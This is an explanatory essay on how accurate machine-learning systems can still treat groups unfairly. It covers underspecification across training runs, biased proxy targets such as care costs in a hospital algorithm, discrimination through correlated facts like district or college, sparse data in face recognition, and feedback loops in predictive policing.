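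A requirement in neither place does not constrain the result. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, write that an objective about one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box and a vase of water is in its path, it will probably knock the vase over. It may do a lot of damage for a tiny advantage. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage walls and electrical sockets, and it may not be feasible to list everything in advance. A bank has one advantage over the robot's designer, because it knows from long experience and the law which groups to check.

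### Why an impartial procedure can be unfair

The bank's model may be unfair to women or minorities even though computers have no wish to harm them and the bank never rewarded the model for doing so. Thomas and colleagues give two reasons why this can happen. Two rules may share the highest score although only one of them misbehaves, in which case the procedure may return either. Or misbehaviour may go along with a higher score, through a connection that nobody anticipated, in which case the procedure will often return the rule that misbehaves.

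They illustrate the unanticipated connection with a simulation of job applicants that is simple enough to check by hand. The applicants belong to two groups of equal size. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. An applicant's résumé score is their aptitude plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. To predict aptitude from the résumé score, the employer fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The employer doesn't include group membership in the fit.

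Thomas and colleagues measure discrimination as the average overestimate for group A minus the average overestimate for group B, which is zero for a line that treats both alike. They don't count it as discrimination if the line predicts higher aptitude for group A, since group A's aptitude really is higher. They generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants each and fitted a line to every one. The lines underrated group A and overrated group B, and the measure averaged −0.67, which is large when most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3.

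With unlimited data, the line would be:

predicted aptitude = 2/3 × résumé score

The average résumé score in group A is 1, so the average prediction is 0.67, but the group's average aptitude is 1. In group B, the average prediction is −0.67 and the average aptitude is −1. On average, the predictions therefore underestimate group A by a third of a point and overestimate group B by the same amount, which gives the difference of −0.67.

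Noise in the résumé scores causes the gap. Some high scores are partly luck, so the line with the smallest squared error shrinks every score by a third, which pulls all the predictions towards the overall average of zero. That hurts people with above-average aptitude, most of whom are in group A. A line that predicted aptitude equal to the résumé score would have no gap between the groups, but its average squared error would be 1 instead of 0.67, so least squares does not produce it.

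Thomas and colleagues then rule out the causes that people usually suspect. Neither group was a minority in the data. The recorded aptitudes were true, so they contained no prejudice. More data would not have helped, because the gap is the same with unlimited data. The line could not have used group membership directly, because group membership was not an input. The researchers are not quite right that no curve would fit better than the straight line. For a résumé score x, the best possible prediction is (x + tanh(x/2))/2, where tanh is a standard S-shaped function. But that curve leaves a gap of about −0.65, so their conclusion that the unfairness comes from the objective still holds.

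Fitting a separate line for each group would close the gap here, but the employer would need enough data on each group and would have to know every applicant's group, which résumés usually leave out. Thomas and colleagues found that, in a different made-up population, separate lines fitted to only five people from each group left an average gap of 0.42.

The simulation depends on a real difference in aptitude between the groups. If their averages were equal, least squares would produce no gap on this measure. The simulation therefore proves that an objective can cause unfairness even without bad data, but it can't show how often that happens. Thomas and colleagues also found a gap between men and women in predictions of real students' grades, and they propose training methods with built-in limits on such gaps.

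### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The other possibility, a tie between a rule that misbehaves and one that doesn't, is common in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on test data. Test data here are cases from the same source as the training data that the designer holds back to check the finished model. These models may behave very differently when people use them elsewhere.

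An example from epidemiology shows how this can happen even with perfect data. In a simple model of an epidemic, each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average. Case numbers initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only this rate can be estimated from the early data. If β is 0.5 and D is 5, the rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If β is 0.4 and D is 10, it is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 again. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is about 23 per cent in the first case and about 40 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

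They found the same thing with gender stereotypes. They trained an early language model, BERT, five times on the same text, then trained each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Their judgments all matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90.

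D'Amour and colleagues then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". A model without gender associations would rate the first sentence as equally similar to the other two. Across the models, the correlation between these associations and the share of women in each occupation in American statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy was only weakly related to this correlation, so a designer could have had an accurate model with much weaker stereotypes but, judging by accuracy alone, had no reason to prefer it. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent, while the correlation with the occupational figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

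The evidence on skin colour is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions. The copies' accuracy for some skin types varied more than their overall accuracy did. According to a statistical test, this extra variation was probably not due to chance for one of the darker types, but chance could explain it for a lighter type. The researchers describe the results as exploratory.

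A tie of this kind differs from what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, in which the highest-scoring model must have the fault. For example, one skin-cancer system relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training pictures, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower. The line in the simulation of job applicants is also a structural failure, because every large training set leads to nearly the same unfair line.

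### How much is left to chance?

Later experiments confirm that chance can matter a lot, though not for every system or every person. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. On recordings like those used in training, the six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on these.

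Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the model compresses sound, which engineers choose deliberately. The seed accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8 per cent. For gaps by age and gender, compression mattered more than the seed. When they roughly doubled the training recordings and made them more varied, the seed mattered much less but still had some influence. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar effect for model size. The word predictions of large language models trained from different seeds diverge and then converge, while those of small models never converge. That is encouraging for large models, but models that predict similar words may still treat people differently.

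The choice of model family can matter as much as the seed. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records from prisons in Catalonia to predict who would return to prison. Two types of model were about equally accurate, at 64 and 65 per cent. The share of people wrongly flagged differed across groups defined by age, sex and nationality, and the widest gap between any two groups was 11.4 points for one type of model and 2.5 points for the other.

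But Singh and Castillo also found that ties between models need not affect most people. They collected 78 models with nearly equal accuracy and similar gaps between groups, and two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91 per cent of prisoners. Most disagreements were about prisoners whose scores were close to the cutoff. They had required every model to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, which may have made the models more alike.

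Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, asked how much fairness a designer gives up by picking at random among equally accurate models. They found that a randomly chosen model was much less fair than the fairest one. The rate of favourable predictions could be made equal for two groups with a loss of less than half a percentage point of accuracy in standard data sets about German borrowers and American patients, and slightly over two points in one about incomes. These figures are optimistic, because the analysis covered every possible set of decisions, including some that no ordinary training procedure would find. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) concludes that developers have little reason to expect a model to be fair unless they define fairness and optimise for it.

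AI companies also write documents that describe how their chatbots should behave, and train the models to follow them. These documents have gaps too, though they may look like a return to hand-written rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a manager wants a paragraph assuring the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve leading models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

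Companies have different rules, so differences between their models don't necessarily indicate gaps in those rules. Better evidence comes from five OpenAI models that share one published set of rules. Where these models disagreed most, language models used as graders found that all five fell short of the rules in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent where the five models disagreed little. Any two graders agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, partly because they interpreted the rules differently.

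### Social bias as an accident

AI safety researchers call harm that arises this way an accident. Amodei and colleagues define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from a wrong objective, carelessness about the learning process or other mistakes in building a system. They also describe an accident as a case where the designer had a certain task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results.

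Social bias often fits this definition. For example, a firm that wants good employees might train a model on its managers' past decisions and get a system that turns away qualified women. Nobody asked for that result, but the specification allowed it. Amodei and colleagues list fairness as a separate concern, alongside privacy and security, so applying their definition to bias extends what they wrote. The extension is natural because their account of how accidents happen doesn't depend on the kind of harm that follows.

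The word "accident" fits less well when the harm was predictable. After a decade of news about biased hiring software, a firm can hardly call another case unexpected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines the term more narrowly, requiring that the developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. A firm that never compared its model's results for men and women would have trouble meeting that definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests the older definitions against real cases to find what they leave out. Others object that the word excuses the people responsible.

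### Wrong or incomplete?

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by the stage at which something went wrong. If the objective is wrong, the system causes harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Rudner and Toner's example is Amazon's recruitment tool, which the company trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. Better training would only have made the tool imitate Amazon's past hiring more closely. It gave high ratings to candidates who resembled those employees, and lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

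A specification can also be correct but incomplete. Judging how similar two sentences are was a sensible task for the BERT models, and some of the models that did it best had fairly weak gender stereotypes, but the designer had included nothing to favour those models over the others. In a third kind of accident, the objective is correct but the data are too few or poorly chosen, or the model is too simple to learn the task.

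Each fault needs a different repair. Amazon needed a different target, whereas the designer of a sentence-similarity model could keep the target and add a test for stereotypes. More data would help with the third kind of accident but would not have helped Amazon.

Training the same model several times with different seeds can help distinguish a wrong specification from an incomplete one. If the bias varies a lot from run to run, the specification probably left it open. A bias that returns every time suggests a wrong specification, but doesn't prove it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports tests of coding models on incomplete task descriptions. In one set of tasks, between 50 and 73 per cent of these descriptions led a model to write ten programs that all behaved identically, even though the descriptions allowed several readings. Training may likewise produce the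 same biased model in every run although an equally accurate and fairer one exists, so a designer has to look for the fairer one directly.

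## How can an accurate system treat people unfairly?

Suppose a health insurer wants to give extra nursing care to its sickest members, and finds them with a system that predicts each person's care costs for next year. Its members fall into two equally ill groups. Care costs $2,000 a year per chronic condition in group A but only $1,500 in group B, because people in group B see specialists less often. The system predicts every cost exactly, and the insurer offers a nurse to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. Members of group A therefore qualify with six conditions (6 × $2,000), while members of group B need eight (8 × $1,500).

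The system predicts spending without error, so more data or a better model would not help. The problem is that the insurer wanted to know who was ill. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this a proxy-construct mismatch, meaning that a recorded outcome imperfectly captures what an organisation cares about. The mismatch is unfair here because cost understates illness more in one group than in the other. If care cost $1,750 per condition in both groups, cost would be a good guide to illness and the mismatch would not be unfair.

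### The care-management study

American health systems did something very similar. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

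Outsiders can rarely examine how a commercial algorithm works, but these researchers had its scores, inputs and target, along with patients' later medical records. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile.

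At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney disease than white patients with the same score.

To see how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. Black patients' share of the list rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real system would probably achieve a smaller increase, because the simulation used each patient's actual illnesses during the year, which a hospital could not know in advance.

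The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Race was not an input. Cost was a conventional target. Insurers record it for everybody, sick people cost more on average, and one purpose of the programmes is to save money. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

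### Calibration against the wrong outcome

A company that checked this algorithm for racial bias in the usual way could easily have found nothing. Obermeyer and colleagues used calibration, the standard that COMPAS approximately met. For a score R and an outcome Y, it can be written as:

E(Y | R, Black) = E(Y | R, white)

Here E(Y | R, Black) is the average outcome among Black patients with score R. The two sides are nearly equal if Y is the cost of care, but clearly unequal if Y is the number of chronic conditions. At the median score, care in the following year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

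The insurer in the opening example shows why a score can't pass both checks. Let H be a member's number of conditions. At any given score, the average cost in group A is 2,000 × E(H | R, A), and in group B it is 1,500 × E(H | R, B). Calibration for cost makes these equal, so:

E(H | R, B) / E(H | R, A) = 2,000 / 1,500 = 1.33

People in group B are therefore a third sicker than people in group A with the same score, however good the model is.

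In the hospital's data, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Comparing patients with the same specific illnesses narrowed the difference to $1,144. Black patients had less surgery in hospital and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include poorer patients' difficulties with transport, child care and time off work, as well as distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

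Making such a system more accurate can make it less fair. Suppose the insurer's system used only the number of conditions people had, and not their group. It would predict the average of $1,750 per condition, so people in both groups would qualify at seven conditions, as the insurer wanted. But an auditor who checked costs would object that the system predicts $12,250 for everyone with seven conditions, when those in group A cost $14,000 and those in group B cost $10,500. Adding group membership as an input would correct these predictions and bring back the cutoffs of six and eight.

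*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) found this effect in artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had modelled on the real ones. Among patients given the same score by a model trained to predict cost without knowing their race, white patients cost more and Black patients were sicker. Adding race as an input removed the difference in cost at the cutoff studied but increased the difference in illness.

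Adding race to a model can help when the model predicts the outcome that matters. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, used an American health survey that includes laboratory tests to predict diabetes. Their model without race gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15 per cent, although nearly 2 per cent of such patients had diabetes. The recommended cutoff for screening was 1.5 per cent, so the patient would have missed a worthwhile test. Adding race corrected the estimate. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treat calibration as a principle of fairness. That is reasonable when the model predicts the disease itself, but calibrating a model that predicts cost does not ensure fairness.

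### What retraining on other targets achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, among patients held back from training.

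| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The models performed fairly similarly by ordinary measures. The model that predicted conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and somewhat better at finding ill ones. But the proportion of Black patients in its top group was nearly twice as high, so the choice of what to predict affected the racial makeup of that group much more than it affected accuracy.

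Doctors did not make up for the difference. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and chance could explain the gap. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the two teams replaced the cost target with one that combined cost and health, this excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The new scores were calculated on past records, and the manufacturer had not yet put the new target into use when the study was published, so the study can't show whether more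 Black patients received care.

### Where the score errs and for whom

The 2019 study compared Black and white patients with the same score but did not separate two possible reasons for the gap. The score might be too low for a certain kind of patient of any race, a group that includes more Black patients, or it might be too low for Black patients compared with similar white patients. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the artificial records to distinguish these possibilities.

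The researchers first converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. They then grouped patients with similar medical histories into five "pockets", using the features that best predict illness and ignoring race and sex. They defined the pockets from one part of the data and measured the errors on another, so that chance patterns in the first part could not cause false alarms in the second.

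Across all patients, the score looked very accurate, predicting an average of 1.35 conditions when the actual average was 1.36. But it was wrong for every group. It was too low by 0.78 conditions for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up about a third of the total, and too high by between 0.19 and 0.72 for the four healthier groups. Under a second grouping, the score predicted an average of 4.3 conditions for the 3 per cent of patients with kidney disease and the most earlier conditions, who actually had an average of 7.7.

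Both reasons for the racial gap applied. The score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. Part of this gap arose because 49 per cent of the records for Black patients fell in the high-blood-pressure pocket, compared with 33 per cent for white patients. By a rough calculation from these averages, that difference accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.65. Most of the rest came from a gap between Black and white patients in the same pocket, which reached 0.61 in the high-blood-pressure pocket.

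Raising the score for everyone in the high-blood-pressure pocket would help many Black patients but leave the gap within the pocket. Changing the target dealt with both problems. Modenesi and colleagues trained two simple models that differed only in their target. The model that predicted conditions had no detectable racial gap in any pocket, although a small gap of 0.13 remained overall. The model that predicted cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, so the same bad target can favour one group and hurt another. These findings come from artificial records, and Modenesi and colleagues warn that they may not hold for the original patients.

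### Noticing a bad target when nobody recorded the true outcome

Modenesi and colleagues could find these errors only because the records included a better outcome than cost. They point out that auditing a system against the recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, likewise argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. Often the data contain no measure of what matters. A lender, for example, has records of income but none of creditworthiness.

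The simplest precaution is to write down what the system ought to predict before looking at the data. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, call this the ideal target and compare it with the actual target. In their example, an employee asks the head of a health team what its "risk engine" predicts and is told that it predicts risk. The employee learns only from the developer's promotional material that "risk" means medical spending over the next year. The *Playbook* maintains that no automatic check can replace this step. Based on work with dozens of organisations, it reports that systems with the wrong target are far more common than systems that have the right target but predict it poorly for some groups. Those organisations were not a random sample, but they show that the health-care algorithm was not an isolated case.

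Designers often have practical reasons to settle for a poor target. Guerdan (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they choose targets. They wanted a target to be valid, but also simple, predictable, usable in other settings and cheap to obtain. If a candidate was hard to predict, they might swap it for another, so an outcome that is easy to predict can displace one that better reflects the system's purpose.

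A designer who has several stand-ins can train on one and check the results against the others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness. If two stand-ins disagree, at least one is misleading for some group, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Mhasawade and colleagues conclude that their method needs at least one unbiased measure to expose a biased one, and they leave open what to do without it. If two stand-ins agree, that doesn't prove they are unbiased, because both may have the same fault.

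Sometimes the true outcome is merely slow to arrive or hard to measure. For these cases, *proxymate* (2026) proposes checking a stand-in at four levels: whether the people in the data represent the population, whether the stand-in measures the outcome well for individuals, whether it leads to the right decisions, and whether it still works in other settings. In two of the paper's six applications, no candidate stand-in passed the checks. A designer may then do better to wait for the true outcome or collect new data.

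Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests whether a system predicts something it shouldn't, such as race, as well as it predicts a permitted outcome, such as grades. For each outcome separately, the tester converts the system's scores into probabilities and measures how far these are from the true values. The test assumes that the system predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the permitted one, and the system passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. Failing is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

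Coston tried this on a model that uses admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race, even in a version trained to hide racial information. For 91 per cent of students, the original model predicted race more closely than any other outcome.

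That 91 per cent exaggerates the problem, because 93 per cent of the students in the data are white. Giving every student a 93 per cent chance of being white would be close to the truth for nearly all of them, whereas giving every student a 50 per cent chance of above-median grades would be uninformative. A fairer comparison is how often the model ranks two students in the right order, which does not depend on group size. A random white student gets a higher score than a random non-white student 89 per cent of the time, but a student with above-median first-year grades outscores one with below-median grades only 63 per cent of the time. Coston's worry about the model is therefore justified, though the test may fail systems too readily when one group is much larger than the other.

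Passing the test would not show that a system's target is a good one. COMPAS narrowly failed to show that it predicted re-arrest better than it predicted race, but Coston notes that even a pass would have left open whether re-arrest is a fair measure of crime. The health-care algorithm might well have passed with cost as the permitted outcome and race as the forbidden one, because it predicted cost well and the problem was the use of cost as the target.

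### The limits of measuring health instead

Counting illnesses was a clear improvement on counting dollars, but doctors can record only the illnesses they find. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that medical data are affected by underdiagnosis and by barriers that keep vulnerable people from care. In the 2019 study, Black patients averaged more active chronic conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20) but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.31 against 4.94). Doctors may therefore have missed more of the Black patients' illnesses, in which case the true gap in illness was larger than the measured one. In the opening example, if doctors had found only six of the eight conditions that a member of group B had, a system that predicted recorded conditions would still rate that person the same as someone in group A who had six.

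Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients who were tested. A count of conditions also gives mild and severe illness the same weight.

A model can learn from complete and accurate health records and still predict the wrong thing. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a neural network from the 1990s that learned from Pittsburgh-area hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as low-risk. The records were correct, and fewer of these patients had died because hospitals had treated them so aggressively. But a doctor deciding who needs a bed wants to know how likely patients are to die if everyone gets the same treatment. A hospital that followed the prediction would have withheld the care that had kept people with asthma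 alive. Tal argues that better data can make this kind of error more pronounced, because the pattern in the records is real.

The care-management programmes have a similar difficulty. They are meant for the people who would gain most from a nurse's help, and health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest needs. That may often be true, but someone with two badly managed conditions could gain more than someone with six stable ones. To find out who gains most, a hospital would have to compare similar patients who did and did not receive the extra care.

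## How can a system discriminate by a trait it was never given?

Deleting a protected trait from the records doesn't stop a system from discriminating by it, because other facts in the records can reveal it. Suppose two equally qualified groups of 100 people apply to a firm, and its managers hire 50 from the first group and 30 from the second. The firm trains a model on these decisions but leaves out group membership, so the model's only input is the district each applicant lives in. In the first group, 80 people live in district 1 and 20 in district 2. In the second group, 20 live in district 1 and 80 in district 2.

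If the managers ignored district, they hired 40 people from the first group and 6 from the second in district 1, or 46 of the 100 applicants. In district 2 they hired 10 and 24, or 34 of 100. The model therefore scores everyone in district 1 at 0.46 and everyone in district 2 at 0.34. If the firm accepts everyone who scores above 0.40, it takes 80 people from the first group and 20 from the second. The gap between the two groups' hiring rates grows from 20 percentage points under the managers to 60 under the model.

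The cutoff causes the increase. If the firm instead hired by lottery, giving people in district 1 a 46 per cent chance and people in district 2 a 34 per cent chance, it would hire about 44 people from the first group and 36 from the second, a smaller gap than the managers' decisions produced.

People discriminated this way long before machine learning. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) gives the example of redlining, in which banks refused loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods. The banks treated everyone in a neighbourhood alike, but the excluded neighbourhoods had far more non-white residents than average. European law calls it indirect discrimination when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

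### Records of past decisions

Amazon had this problem with the words in résumés. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that a team at the company began in 2014 to build software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models and trained them on some 50,000 terms from past résumés. By 2015, the company had realised that the models favoured men for technical jobs. They penalised the word "women's", marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges, and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat particular terms neutrally, but it could not be sure that they wouldn't sort candidates unfairly in other ways.

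It is less clear that the models copied unfair decisions. Rudner and Toner describe the training data as résumés of people Amazon had hired, but Dastin describes it as résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men. The models may have repeated the managers' prejudice if they learned from hiring decisions. But if they learned what a typical applicant looked like, the small number of women could have lowered women's ratings even with fair managers.

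The tool had other faults, such as recommending unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody has shown how many women, if any, were turned down for a job because of the tool.

A more recent allegation of copying concerns Earnest, an American student-loan company that agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement announced in July 2025. The settlement document, an *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges that until 2018 Earnest's staff could overrule its scoring model at their discretion, and that some applicants with similar finances got different results. It also alleges that the company then designed another model at least partly to replicate those decisions.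 Earnest denies the allegations.

### Facts that stand in for a trait

Even hand-written rules can discriminate by a trait they don't include, if they use facts correlated with it. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO gave students a risk score to help it find those who claimed a grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The rules used only the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents got higher scores.

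Holstege and colleagues grouped 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters by these facts, without using any data on their origins. They then estimated from national statistics how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

| | Students | Flagged as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Cluster 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
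| Cluster 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

DUO flagged about 28 per cent of students with a non-European background and 18 per cent of other students, assuming that students in the same cluster were equally likely to be flagged whatever their background. In 2024, the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

Distance can be relevant, since a student whose parents live nearby has less reason to rent a room. A designer can't simply delete every fact linked to a protected trait, because some of those facts can also be relevant to the decision. The Earnest case raises the same difficulty. Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models used the average default rate on loans to students of the applicant's college. That rate may help to predict who will repay, but according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5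 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025), using it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

Leaving the trait out also makes discrimination harder to detect. The bias in DUO's rules went unnoticed for more than ten years. The agency had no record of students' origins, so it had to ask the national statistics office for totals by origin. Žliobaitė argues that a model should not use the trait to make decisions, but that designers need past records to include it so they can check for indirect discrimination.

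### Groups with few examples

A system can also fail a group because its designers had few examples from that group. Suppose a company trains a model to block fake names on its website. In a culture where most people share a small set of names, an unusual name is a reason for suspicion. A model trained mainly on that culture would learn to flag unusual names, which is backwards for a culture where most names are unique and a common name is more suspicious.

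In the best-known case, face analysis software works worse on darker skin without being given a label for skin colour. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of the faces in one standard test collection and 86.2 per cent in another. The overall error rate on such a collection can hide a serious fault. If a system gets 1 per cent of lighter faces wrong and 20 per cent of darker ones, its overall error rate on the second collection is only 3.6 per cent. Tests at the time found that software for recognising gender was much less accurate for Black women than for white men, and researchers blamed the lack of Black and female faces in the training data.

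Newer systems are better, but the problem remains. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* describes tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory of the software police use to search a national database of photographs. At a lower accuracy setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people, 5.5 per cent for Black people and 9.9 per cent for Black women. The tests did not examine the cause of this gap, so it may not be scarce training data.

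Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that independent testing found replacement software to be free of bias, and that police should be able to use it in 2027. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says an official inspection found that police were still using the old software. UK police make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

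Other researchers are more positive. The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* says that current systems are no less accurate for non-white faces, and that the British database search returns the right person in 99 per cent of cases. But a search that nearly always finds people who are in the database can still produce false matches for people who are not.

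More accurate recognition can also put a group at a disadvantage. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* describes a Cambridge study of cameras that compare passers-by with a police watchlist. The system was more likely to correctly identify Black participants than participants from other ethnic groups. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, pointed out that a Black offender is therefore more likely to be caught than a white one. The National Physical Laboratory also found the highest rate of correct matches among Black men, but the difference could be due to chance.

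### Predictions that create their own evidence

Some systems influence the records from which they later learn. Suppose drug offences are equally common in two districts, but police records show 60 in district A and 40 in district B. Each month, a program sends the patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol records 10 offences wherever it goes. After a year, the records show 180 offences in district A and still 40 in district B. District A's share has risen from 60 to 82 per cent, although drug offences are no more common there. Dividing the patrols in proportion to the records would not correct the error, because district A's share would stay at 60 per cent instead of falling to the true 50.

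In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software, on police records from Oakland, California. The algorithm did not use race, but it would have directed drug policing at Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although both groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. When they added simulated arrests from this policing to the data, the algorithm concentrated even more on the same areas. The study doesn't show what any police force actually did.

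Danielle Ensign and colleagues later showed mathematically how such loops arise. They also proposed having the program learn only from crimes that were surprising given its own predictions, and tested this remedy in simulation. When police find many offences in a place where the program has sent many officers, that is weak evidence that the place is unusual.

More recent work shows that even an accurate record of where people were arrested can mislead a model. If police catch half of all offences in district A and a fifth in district B, and one person from each district has two past arrests, the person from district A has probably committed about four offences and the person from district B about ten. Yet the person from district A may be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests would then give that person a higher risk score for living in district A.

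*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives a rule for this in simple models. Leaving out an extra fact, here the district, improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are similar on the other facts, it tends to rise with the recorded outcome but fall with the true one, or the reverse. So a fact that makes the model better at predicting arrests can make it worse at predicting crime.

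The rule is hard to use because nobody records all crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real arrest records for 25,918 cases but had to simulate the offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than similar people arrested elsewhere, and hurt when they assumed that those people were much more likely to.

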